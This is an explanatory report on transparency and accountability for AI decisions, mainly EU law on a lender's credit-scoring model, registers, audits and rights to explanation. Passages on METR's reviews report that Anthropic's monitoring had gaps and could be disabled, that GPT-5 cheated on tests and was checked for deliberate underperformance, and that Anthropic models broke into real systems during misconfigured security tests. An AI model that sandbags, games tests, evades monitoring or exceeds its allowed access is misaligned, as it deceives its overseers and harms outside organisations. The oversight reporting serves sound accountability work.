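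Independent experts wrote a voluntary code on how to comply. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* describes it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) summarises the code's main demand on providers as "multilayered" marking, which combines techniques so that removing one does not remove them all. Companies that don't sign must show authorities that their own methods are adequate and can expect more questions.

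About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. On 18 November the European Commission (2026) listed 266, of which 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed as providers, but the AI company xAI and the image generator Midjourney have not. Signatories promise to follow a method, and the counts don't measure how many marks survive once people crop, compress and repost a picture.

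When Meta signed, it warned that a growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people", PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026) reports. Meta has an interest in fewer duties, but the Commission shares this worry, which it calls "banner blindness". If every customer message carries an AI label, Ana will soon stop noticing the labels.

### Entries in public registers

A register lets people learn about a system before it affects them. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers of city algorithms in 2020, and the AI Act provides for an EU-wide database of high-risk systems.

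*Article 49*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of most systems on the Annex III list to register themselves and the system before selling it. Public authorities must also register their use of such a system. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead. Under Annex VIII, the provider's entry includes a short description of the system's inputs and operating logic and, in most cases, its instructions for use. If the instructions for a credit-scoring system warn that scores are unreliable for applicants with short credit histories, a consumer group could therefore read a warning that would otherwise reach only the lender.

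Private deployers don't have to register, so Ana could look up the supplier's product and still not learn that her lender uses it. The European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* will show which systems are on sale to banks, insurers and private employers, but not which ones they use. For these deployers, the description on the trial version of the website, "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU", is too broad.

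Police and migration authorities will register in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Their entries will also contain less than those in the public section, leaving out the description of inputs and operating logic, the instructions for use and the summaries of impact assessments. Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) objected that the public would not even learn that an authority uses a high-risk system. The people most exposed to state power will therefore learn the least from the register. Police have a fair reason to hide details that would help a suspect evade detection. That reason is much weaker for hiding the fact that a border force uses software to assess asylum claims, and it does not explain why entries the public cannot see should omit how a system works.

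Some Annex III systems escape the high-risk rules because their provider concludes that they pose no significant risk. The Commission wanted to drop the duty to register these systems, but Parliament and the Council restored it, as usd notes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) does shorten the registration entry by deleting two items, including the summary of the provider's grounds for claiming the exemption. Outsiders will see which legal condition a provider relies on but not why the provider thinks it applies. Credit scoring systems can't use this exemption, because the Act always treats Annex III systems that profile people as high-risk.

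The public cannot consult the database yet. *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026) quotes a press report of 28 July 2026 that gave the second half of 2027 as the opening date. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 49, so the duty to register formally applies, but there is nowhere to register. Like the right to an explanation, this duty will probably have little practical effect before December 2027, and the supplier's existing trees may be exempt even then.

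British experience suggests that a working register can also stay nearly empty. The UK government published a standard form for recording algorithmic tools in 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025, though a National Audit Office survey of 87 public bodies in autumn 2023 had found that 37% already used AI. The two figures don't give a compliance rate, because the standard covers only tools that influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly, and some records came from bodies outside central government. Still, departments seem to have been slow to record their tools, and the committee criticised them for it. Because the government keeps no complete list of tools in use, nobody outside it can tell which ones are missing from the register.

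### Published documentation of models

Documentation can give an outsider something to test. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents describing what a model is for, how its makers tested it and how well it performs for different groups of people. A card for the lender's trees could show how often they refuse young applicants who would have repaid, compared with older ones. A reader could then ask whether the lender should use the trees at all. But the supplier writes the card, and a reader without the model or the data has to trust its figures.

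The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by a team led from Stanford University, measures how much the makers of large general-purpose models publish about them. It gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators it meets, such as disclosing the sources of its training data, the computing power it used, or how many people use the model.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average out of 100 |
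|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 |

In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and what happens after release.

The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the change in companies' behaviour. In 2024 the researchers scored only developers that agreed to submit a report, who are likely to be more open than the rest. In 2025 they added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and introduced new indicators, including some on how companies acquire data. The wide gap between companies' scores is a more secure finding. IBM sells models commercially and still scored 95, so competition alone can't explain a score of 14. Developers also earn points for disclosing information whether or not it reflects well on them, so reporting a poor test result still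 earns the point.

The law now requires some of this. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and a California law on training-data disclosure has been in force since January 2026. The more detailed technical documentation that the AI Act requires goes to the AI Office, national authorities and companies that build on the model. Some developers also publish safety frameworks, but these address catastrophic risks and would not help anyone judge a credit score.

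### Seeing a system and holding it to account

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), the communication scholar Mike Ananny and the researcher Kate Crawford dispute an assumption behind all these measures, that people who can see inside a system can govern it. One of the ten limits of transparency they list is that disclosure may have no connection to power. If a lender publishes figures showing that it wrongly refuses far more young people than old, and no one can make it stop, publishing them changes nothing and may teach readers that complaining is pointless. Companies can also release so much material that readers miss the important part. And software changes, so a description written in March may not fit the model that scores Ana in November.

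Ananny and Crawford's most telling objection is that transparency leaves each individual to find the information, understand it and act on it. Ana would have to read a privacy policy, a register entry and a model card, compare them with those of other lenders, and then switch to another lender, if one would accept her. Ananny and Crawford would rather look across a system than inside it, at how the software, the staff who use it, the data and the institution's incentives together produce an outcome. At the lender, this would include the cut-off and the profit calculation behind it, neither of which appears in the trees.

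The usual reply is that Ana doesn't have to read the disclosures herself. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada rely on journalists and researchers to read them for everyone else, and this has sometimes worked. LAION, a German non-profit, published an index of more than five billion captioned images that developers used to train image generators. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory searched the index and found links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse, and LAION withdrew the index. Outsiders could not have run this search on a company's secret dataset.

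A Dutch case is closer to Ana's. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine Wired obtained a model that Rotterdam had used to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations. Like the lender's system, it combined several hundred decision trees. The reporters ran profiles through it and showed in 2023 that being a woman, being a parent or speaking poor Dutch raised a person's risk score, which no welfare recipient could have worked out alone.

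These cases answer the objection about the burden on individuals, but they depended on access to the data or the model. The Stanford researchers had the dataset, and the reporters got the model through freedom-of-information requests. A banner or a privacy policy would have given either team almost nothing to work with. Campaigners sometimes have to go to court for this kind of access, as they did for the source code of BOSCO, a Spanish program that decides who gets an electricity discount.

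The objection about power also still holds. Rotterdam had suspended its model in 2021, after criticism from the city's own auditors and well before the exposé. LAION acted because inaction would have been indefensible. A lender with embarrassing error rates is under less pressure to act, unless a supervisor also reads the figures. Publishing them is still worthwhile, since supervisors often learn of problems from the press, but publication alone does not make the lender accountable to anyone.

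### The lender's notice

The lender needs a text that an applicant can read in under a minute and that also gives outsiders somewhere to start. It could post these five sentences:

| Sentence | What it is for |
|---|---|
| "A computer program scores every loan application made on this website and refuses those below our cut-off, without a member of staff taking part." | Tells applicants which decision the machine makes, which "we use AI" would not |
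| "It uses the details in your application and your payment history, and you can ask us to show you these records and correct them." | Lets applicants look for errors before a refusal |
| "Last year it refused 2,000 of 10,000 applicants, and we estimate that at least half of those refused would have repaid." | Gives consumer groups a figure to follow from year to year, and tells applicants that a refusal is a judgment about odds |
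| "If we refuse you, you can ask us for the reasons and have an employee with the power to change the decision look at your case again." | Points to explanation and human review, which the notice cannot itself provide |
| "[Supplier] made the program, and we publish its test results for different groups of applicants on this page." | Gives journalists and researchers the name that the EU database will not connect to the lender, and something to check |

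The lender's managers will probably want to delete the sentence with the figures, because it sounds like a confession. The estimate follows from the one-in-ten default rate, since even a flawless score would turn away that many good borrowers. No current EU rule requires the lender to publish the estimate. But without the figures, the notice would leave out how often the procedure turns away people who would have repaid. Applicants who know the figure also have a better reason to ask for a review.

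The notice belongs on the application page, above the submit button. The lender can repeat it in the privacy policy but shouldn't put it only there. Once the duty to tell people about high-risk systems applies, the lender can combine that notice with the one for its chatbot, which the European Commission expressly allows. The chatbot must still identify itself in the chat window, because a customer may open the chat without having seen the application page.

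## What to open to regulators and auditors

Anyone can read the lender's notice, but checking its figures requires the lender's records, which the financial supervisor can demand. The supervisor's staff know how credit models go wrong, and it can punish a company that refuses to cooperate. The law also requires it to keep what it receives confidential, so the supplier can let it examine the model's decision trees without revealing them to competitors or to applicants who would tailor their forms to the model.

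The drawback is that everyone else has to trust the supervisor's judgement. If the supervisor examines the trees and closes the case, Ana learns that it found no breach, but not which tests it ran or what it left out. It may have assigned one overworked analyst to the case, or it may be on friendly terms with the banks it supervises. Confidentiality makes both problems harder to notice.

### Levels of access under the AI Act

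According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, the national financial supervisor normally enforces the high-risk rules for lenders, although a member state may choose a different authority. The supervisor can get most material on request, but source code only as a last resort.

Disclosure to regulators and auditors would probably begin with the technical documentation, which Article 11 requires the supplier to write before selling the system and to keep up to date. It covers the design, the origin of the data, the test results, the known risks and the measures for human oversight. *CHAPTER IX*, a page by the law firm Hannes Snellman, shows that it also includes the plan for monitoring the system after sale. A supervisor can learn a lot from this file, but it is the supplier's own account.

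Logs record what the system did in use. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace risky situations and significant changes. If the system started receiving applicants' salaries as zeros on 3 March, good logs would show when the error began and which applicants it affected, whereas documentation written before the sale could not include this information.

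The supervisor can also have full access to the data the supplier used to train, validate and test the system, as far as its work requires. The supplier may provide this access remotely. The supervisor could then check, for example, whether the records of past borrowers list some repaid loans as defaults, an error the trees would have learned as fact.

To get source code, the supervisor must give reasons and meet two conditions. First, the code must be necessary for assessing whether the system meets the Act's technical requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Second, the supervisor must have exhausted the tests and checks it can make with the supplier's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. If young applicants with spotless records kept getting low scores, and neither the documentation nor the data explained why, the supervisor could ask for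 the code. It could not request the code in order to check whether the lender had told Ana about the system, because that duty is not one of the technical requirements.

The supervisor may need the file produced by training rather than the source code. That file contains the questions and numbers that determine Ana's score, while the program that runs the trees could be a standard package that anyone can download. Article 74 doesn't mention the file, and a supplier might argue that it is neither documentation nor code. But the EU's general regulation on product checks, which the AI Act extends to AI systems, lets authorities demand technical data and embedded software. It also lets them obtain a product under a false identity and reverse-engineer it.

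Article 78 requires authorities, and everyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only what is strictly necessary, must keep it secure and must delete it once they no longer need it. The supervisor can announce that a system broke the rules, but it can't send Ana the supplier's files as evidence.

For credit scoring, most of this is still theoretical. Article 74 formally applies, but the requirements the supervisor would check the trees against don't start until December 2027 and may never cover a system already on sale. Until then, the data protection authority is in a stronger position because the GDPR already entitles it to the information it needs for its investigations.

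### What makers of general-purpose models owe

The language model behind the lender's chatbot comes under different rules, which have applied since August 2025. Article 53 requires its developer to give different information to different recipients:

| Recipient | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| The AI Office (the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules) and national authorities, on request | Technical documentation, including how the developer trained and tested the model and the results of evaluations |
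| Companies that build the model into their own AI systems | Enough information about its capabilities and limits for them to meet their own duties |
| The public | A summary of the content used for training |

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to provide the first two sets of documents unless their model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. A lender that buys a finished chatbot receives no information directly under Article 53, because the information goes to the company that built the chatbot.

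This could hold up an investigation if a lender used a language model to score applicants, since the supervisor might be unable to judge the system without information about the underlying model. The pre-Omnibus text of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets the supervisor ask the AI Office for that information, and the office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

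### Frontier developers in three American states

In the EU, a company keeps its technical documentation on file until an authority asks for it. California, New York and Illinois instead require the developers of the most powerful models to publish some information without being asked. Their laws address catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce such risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes a similar duty above the same revenue threshold. Developers must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*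 (November 2026). After 72 hours a developer may know only that something went wrong, but the state can at least start asking questions. California also has a 24-hour deadline for cases with an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). California only requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, if it uses any.

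California lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers will therefore usually know that something is missing, but only the company that removed it explains why. New York also permits redactions for trade secrets. The public has even less access to incident reports in California, which exempts them from public records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries.

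### What a reviewer found in the withheld material

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, has reviewed the internal version of a risk report that the AI developer Anthropic published in August 2026 with some passages removed. The report concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of Anthropic's models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means having aims that their makers did not intend.

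In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The difference matters because good monitoring may keep the risk low as models improve, while limited capabilities will no longer do so once someone builds stronger models.

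ai.rud.is (2026), a site that analysed the public report, noted that the monitoring missed some use of AI agents and that there were simple ways to disable it. Anthropic withheld the details to keep them out of search indexes and training data. That was a sensible precaution, since the details could help people evade the monitoring, and perhaps help a future model trained on them do the same. But withholding the details also left outsiders unable to judge how serious the gaps were.

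Even METR's reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and they called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions.

METR's access has since grown. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that on 15 October Anthropic announced it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same use of its internal systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. The public gained less. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster.

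The effect of such omissions is clearest in one figure from Anthropic's August report, which said publicly that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the real figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. The public wording is accurate for that figure, but many readers would have imagined a lower one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

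As a partial remedy, METR had negotiated permission to disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Reviewers can also judge the redactions themselves. In a review concerning an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages withheld from the public and assessed whether Anthropic had been right to remove them. Readers still have to trust METR, but they no longer rely on Anthropic alone to tell them whether the missing parts matter.

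Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR is understaffed and has close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges is plainly right about the last point, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor after an unwelcome finding. METR's reviews can still be useful, since METR told the public that Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker than advertised, which a compliant reviewer would have had good reason to leave out. But a voluntary arrangement is least dependable when a company has something serious to hide, which is when a supervisor's legal powers matter most.

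### Why querying a model is not enough

An auditor can test a model without any of this access by sending it inputs and studying the outputs, as with the paired applications that would reveal sex discrimination. Such tests are cheap, and the company has little influence over them. In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that being able to query a model is not enough for a rigorous audit. They wanted auditors also to be able to examine its internal workings and to have documents and data about how its developer built it.

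An auditor who can only submit applications and see their scores may miss a rare fault. Suppose a fault in the trees affects one application in 2,000, or five people a year at this lender. If the auditor submits *n* randomly chosen applications, the probability that at least one triggers the fault is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^*n*. That is about 39% for 1,000 applications, and reaching 95% takes about 6,000. The auditor must then also recognise that the score is wrong, although it looks like any other score. An engineer with the file of trees could search it for suspicious branches, such as one that treats a blank salary field as a salary of zero.

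A poor test result from an advanced language model may mean that the model can't do the task or that it is deliberately underperforming. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 helped METR determine that strategic underperformance was unlikely, and uncovered many cases of cheating on the tests. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. METR would have had less reason to trust the scores if it had seen only the model's outputs.

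Some failures don't show up in a finished model's answers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth case. Staff discovered this gap in August because they were assembling material for METR, an outside reviewer. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Querying the models from outside would not have revealed a break-in that took place in January.

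Internal access has a weakness too, because the company supplies the material and may choose flattering documents. A model's written reasoning also need not reflect what drives its answers. An audit therefore needs both internal material and tests of the system's behaviour. If the supplier's documentation reports equal error rates for men and women, the auditor can send the trees invented applications to see whether they behave as described. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, suggests that competing developers will sometimes accept internal access. The pilot covered internal models and non-public information, and METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

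### The company that must answer and the company with the records

All this assumes that somebody kept the evidence. Suppose Ana asks in November why the lender refused her in May. The lender owes her the explanation because it made the decision. But the supplier has updated the trees twice since May, and the lender has kept her application and score but not the version that produced the score. If the lender runs her application through the current trees, it may get a different score, and its explanation would then not account for the decision it made in May.

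Piernot's analysis *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026) treats this as a general problem in EU law. The law increasingly identifies which organisation must explain a decision, but that organisation often lacks the evidence. Companies that connect an AI service to their own software tend to log the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings, thresholds or any later processing. Several suppliers may each hold part of the record, and some of it may not exist.

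Technical standards may help. A draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment in May 2026. It covers how to choose which events to log and how to store and protect the records. The events include signs that someone may have substantially modified the system, and anything that helps a deployer monitor it. The draft is for all sectors, so a supplier would still have to work out what a credit-scoring system should record. If the EU cites the final version, a supplier that follows it is presumed to comply, and the authority has to prove that the logging falls short, as the European Commission explains.

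The draft is aimed mainly at suppliers, but the lender sets the cut-off. For every decision, the lender should therefore keep the data exactly as the system received it, the version of the trees, the score, that day's cut-off and any change an employee made. Its contract should require the supplier to archive every version and help answer questions from Ana or an authority. The AI Act's general minimum for keeping logs is six months, which is too short for a lender that may have to defend a refusal years later.

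### Who should receive what

The AI Act does not require the lender to hire an auditor. If it does hire one, the auditor will not have the powers that the law gives an authority, so their contract has to make up for this. It should guarantee access, impose confidentiality, and let the auditor publish its conclusions and reveal what the lender withheld, without the lender's approval. The lender could then divide its material and the supplier's as follows, though a court or authority may order it to show Ana more if she disputes a claim of secrecy.

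| Material | Public | Ana | Authority | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate and test results by group | Published figures | Published figures | Figures and the calculations behind them | Figures and the calculations behind them |
| Ana's file | Nothing | Her data and the reasons for the refusal | The whole file, if she complains | A sample of applicants' files, without names |
| Technical documentation | A short summary | The same summary | All of it, on request | All of it, in confidence |
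| Logs, model versions and cut-offs | Nothing | Whatever an accurate explanation requires | All relevant entries | All entries for the period under audit |
| Training and test data | A description | The same description | Full access where necessary, remotely if suitable | Access on the supplier's computers |
| The trees | Nothing | Nothing | Test access, and the file if necessary | Test access and the file |
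| Source code | Nothing | Nothing | Only under Article 74's two conditions | Only if other tests leave a question open |
| Audit report | Conclusions and a list of what the lender withheld | The same as the public | The full report | The auditor writes it |

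## How to explain a decision to the person affected

Ana will not see the trees, so she depends on the lender to explain why it refused her. EU law gives her up to three separate rights to an explanation. None prescribes a method, and two methods can produce different but true explanations of the same refusal.

### Three rights to an explanation

Besides the GDPR and the AI Act, Ana can use the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Like any directive, it works through national laws, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026.

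| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on a high-risk system in Annex III, with legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
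| What the lender must explain | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences of the processing | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Start | May 2018 | 20 November 2026, through national law | Formally August 2026, in practice December 2027 at the earliest |

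The conditions that trigger each right matter most when an employee takes part in the decision. Suppose a loan officer had looked at Ana's score, read her file and refused her. The lender could argue that the decision was not solely automated and that the GDPR right did not apply, although this argument would fail under the SCHUFA judgment if the officer had simply followed the score. It would fail under the credit directive in any case, because the directive requires only that the assessment involved automated processing. The directive doesn't require a refusal either, so an applicant who got a smaller loan than she wanted could also ask why.

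Article 86 also covers decisions that people make with a system's help, and it may require a fuller explanation. If the officer refused Ana mainly because of a note about her employer, explaining only her score would leave out one of the main elements of the decision.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, by Łukasz Górski, argues that Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring because Article 18(8) already provides the right. That is convincing for Ana's loan but not for all credit. If an officer uses a score to help decide on a mortgage, the directive doesn't apply and the GDPR right may not either, which leaves a gap for Article 86 to fill.

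Ana should cite both the GDPR and her country's version of the directive in her request. Under the GDPR, the lender has a month to answer. It can take up to two more months if the request is complex, provided it tells her about the extension within the first month.

### The dispute over the GDPR

For years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. In 2017, the year before it began to apply, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that it gave people only a limited "right to be informed". The words "an explanation of the decision" appear in recital 71, but recitals guide interpretation and are not binding. Article 22(3), which is binding, lists the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision, but does not mention explanation. On this reading, the GDPR's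 phrase "the logic involved" meant a general description of the system.

The legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that the GDPR requires *meaningful* information about the logic, and that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights. On the narrow reading, the lender could tell Ana and every other applicant just that its software considers income, payment history and length of residence, but on the broad reading it has to tell Ana how those facts led to her refusal.

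### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) largely ended the dispute. A mobile operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic behind her score. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her anything more. It had already given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this information did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at the score.

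The ruling became final, but the agency sent CK no further information. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, nevertheless decided that the agency had done its duty. CK went to court, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to give her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the formula gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also said the agency should hand over a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check its explanation. She had reason to check, because according to the information she had received, her credit standing was very good, yet the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

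The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The Court reasoned that people have a right to contest an automated decision and can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, so sending CK only the formula on the expert's list would not have been enough.

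The judgment does not prescribe a method, but the Court of Justice's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) mentions that the company could tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

If the lender believes that explaining the decision to Ana would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much she may see. The Court also rejected the Austrian rule that normally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

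Because the Court of Justice only interprets EU law, national courts must apply the standard case by case. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

### The Dutch authority's draft guidance

In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published a 31-page draft on how to meet the standard, and it closed its consultation on 26 May. A workshop notice that month, CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, promised guidance "later this year", but no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The lender can use the draft to gauge what one regulator expects, but can't treat it as settled.

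Under the draft, the lender should give everyone a general explanation before deciding, covering the kinds of data it uses and how heavily each factor counts overall. Ana can then request a personal explanation. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), this should contain the data that counted as factors, the essential elements of the algorithm (including weights and intermediate scores), and the connection between the data and the outcome. The authority suggests a short first layer with more detail a click away. It also wants companies to avoid "may", "could" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court had found unclear. Ana would have nothing to dispute if the lender told her only that her income "may have affected the result".

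The draft is strictest about complex models. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes a spectrum from small decision trees, which people can follow, through larger models that extra techniques can make partly transparent, to opaque models that no current technique explains well enough. A company must establish where its model falls before using it. The lender's several hundred trees probably fall in the middle of this spectrum, but the supplier would have to demonstrate that. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026), companies that use opaque models are unlikely to meet their GDPR duties.

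The draft also rejects the easiest shortcut, asking a language model why it gave its answer. Its example is a model that gives 3 as the square root of 9 and then states that 3 times 3 is 9. That statement is correct, but it describes the answer rather than how the model produced it.

In August 2026 the same authority fined Uber almost €825 million over software that deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. Its main finding was a lack of human involvement, but a spokesman also said that drivers had been told too little about the reasons for the decisions to understand or challenge them (Newman, 2026, *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver-account deactivations*). The authority hasn't said how much of the fine relates to that failure, and Uber has appealed.

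### Two methods applied to Ana's score

Suppose the software converts Ana's estimated default risk into a score, with higher scores for safer applicants. The average applicant scores 650 and the lender approves anyone with at least 620. Ana scores 596.

Feature attribution divides the 54 points between Ana and the average among the facts about her. SHAP starts from the average score of 650 and brings in Ana's own data one input at a time, recording how far the score moves at each step. Where inputs interact, the size of a step depends on which inputs came earlier, so SHAP considers every possible order and averages the results. In symbols, the contribution of input *i* is the average of *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) over all orders, where *S* is the set of inputs already brought in and *v*(*S*) is the expected score at that point. The contributions always add up to the whole gap:

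650 − 30 (missed payment) − 14 (income) − 10 (short residence) = 596

A counterfactual explanation shows what would have changed the decision, rather than comparing Ana with the average applicant. A program searches for an imaginary applicant who resembles Ana as closely as possible but passes. If *x* is Ana's data and *f* the scoring model, the program looks for the *x*′ that minimises the distance *d*(*x*, *x*′) while *f*(*x*′) is at least 620. Somebody has to define that distance by deciding, for example, how a missed payment compares with €300 of monthly income.

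If the three inputs do not interact, the results are easy to work out:

| Change to Ana's data | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 626 | Approved |
| Average income | 610 | Refused |
| Average length of residence | 606 | Refused |
| Average income and average length of residence | 620 | Approved |

Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, proposed counterfactuals for this purpose in the same year that they denied the GDPR contained a right to explanation. The method has since become the standard way to advise people on how to get a different result (Huang and Grote, 2026, *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*). It needs few resources, works with any model, and doesn't require the supplier to disclose its decision trees. Most loan applicants would also understand it more readily than "a contribution of minus 14", since psychologists find that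 children learn to reason about what might have happened somewhere between the ages of five and twelve.

### Choosing which true explanation to give

The table shows two ways Ana could have passed. The lender could truthfully write to her that it would have approved her without the missed payment, or that it would have approved her with an average income and an average length of residence.

Now suppose Ana paid on time, but her bank recorded another customer's missed payment against her name. If she gets the letter about the missed payment, she can spot the mistake immediately and send a bank statement to prove it. If she gets the letter about income and residence instead, she has no reason to suspect a mistake, and may spend years trying to earn more and putting off moving house.

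The lender could send the unhelpful letter in good faith. Engineers often restrict the search to changes a person can make, which rules out age, for example. Nobody can undo a missed payment either, so a conscientious engineer might mark payment history as unchangeable, and the program would return income and residence.

Huang and Grote distinguish *recourse*, which helps someone get a better decision next time, from *contestability*, which requires enough information to support a demand that the decision-maker revoke the decision. Restricting an explanation to facts the person can change makes it more useful for recourse but can make it useless for contesting the decision.

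The Dutch draft describes a Finnish case in which a lender automatically rejected a man's loan application. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. He could not use this to get a loan, but it gave him strong grounds for a complaint. An explanation limited to things he could change would have left it out.

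Attribution also depends on which group the lender compares Ana with. When she is compared with all applicants, the missed payment lowers her score by 30 points and heads her list. When she is compared only with other people who have one missed payment, it doesn't lower her score at all, and her income moves to the top. Both calculations are correct, so an attribution is incomplete unless the lender names the comparison group.

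### Where the methods fail

Changing a fact is sure to win Ana back the points attributed to it only if the model's inputs don't interact. Suppose another lender's model would subtract 40 points for the missed payment alone, 20 for the short residence alone, and only 40 for both together. If SHAP brings in the missed payment first, it assigns 40 points to the payment and none to residence. In the opposite order, it assigns 20 to each. The averages are 30 and 10, as before, and with 14 points off for income, Ana again scores 596. Yet without the missed payment she would reach only 616, and this lender would still refuse her, while the first lender would approve her, even though both models produce the same attribution.

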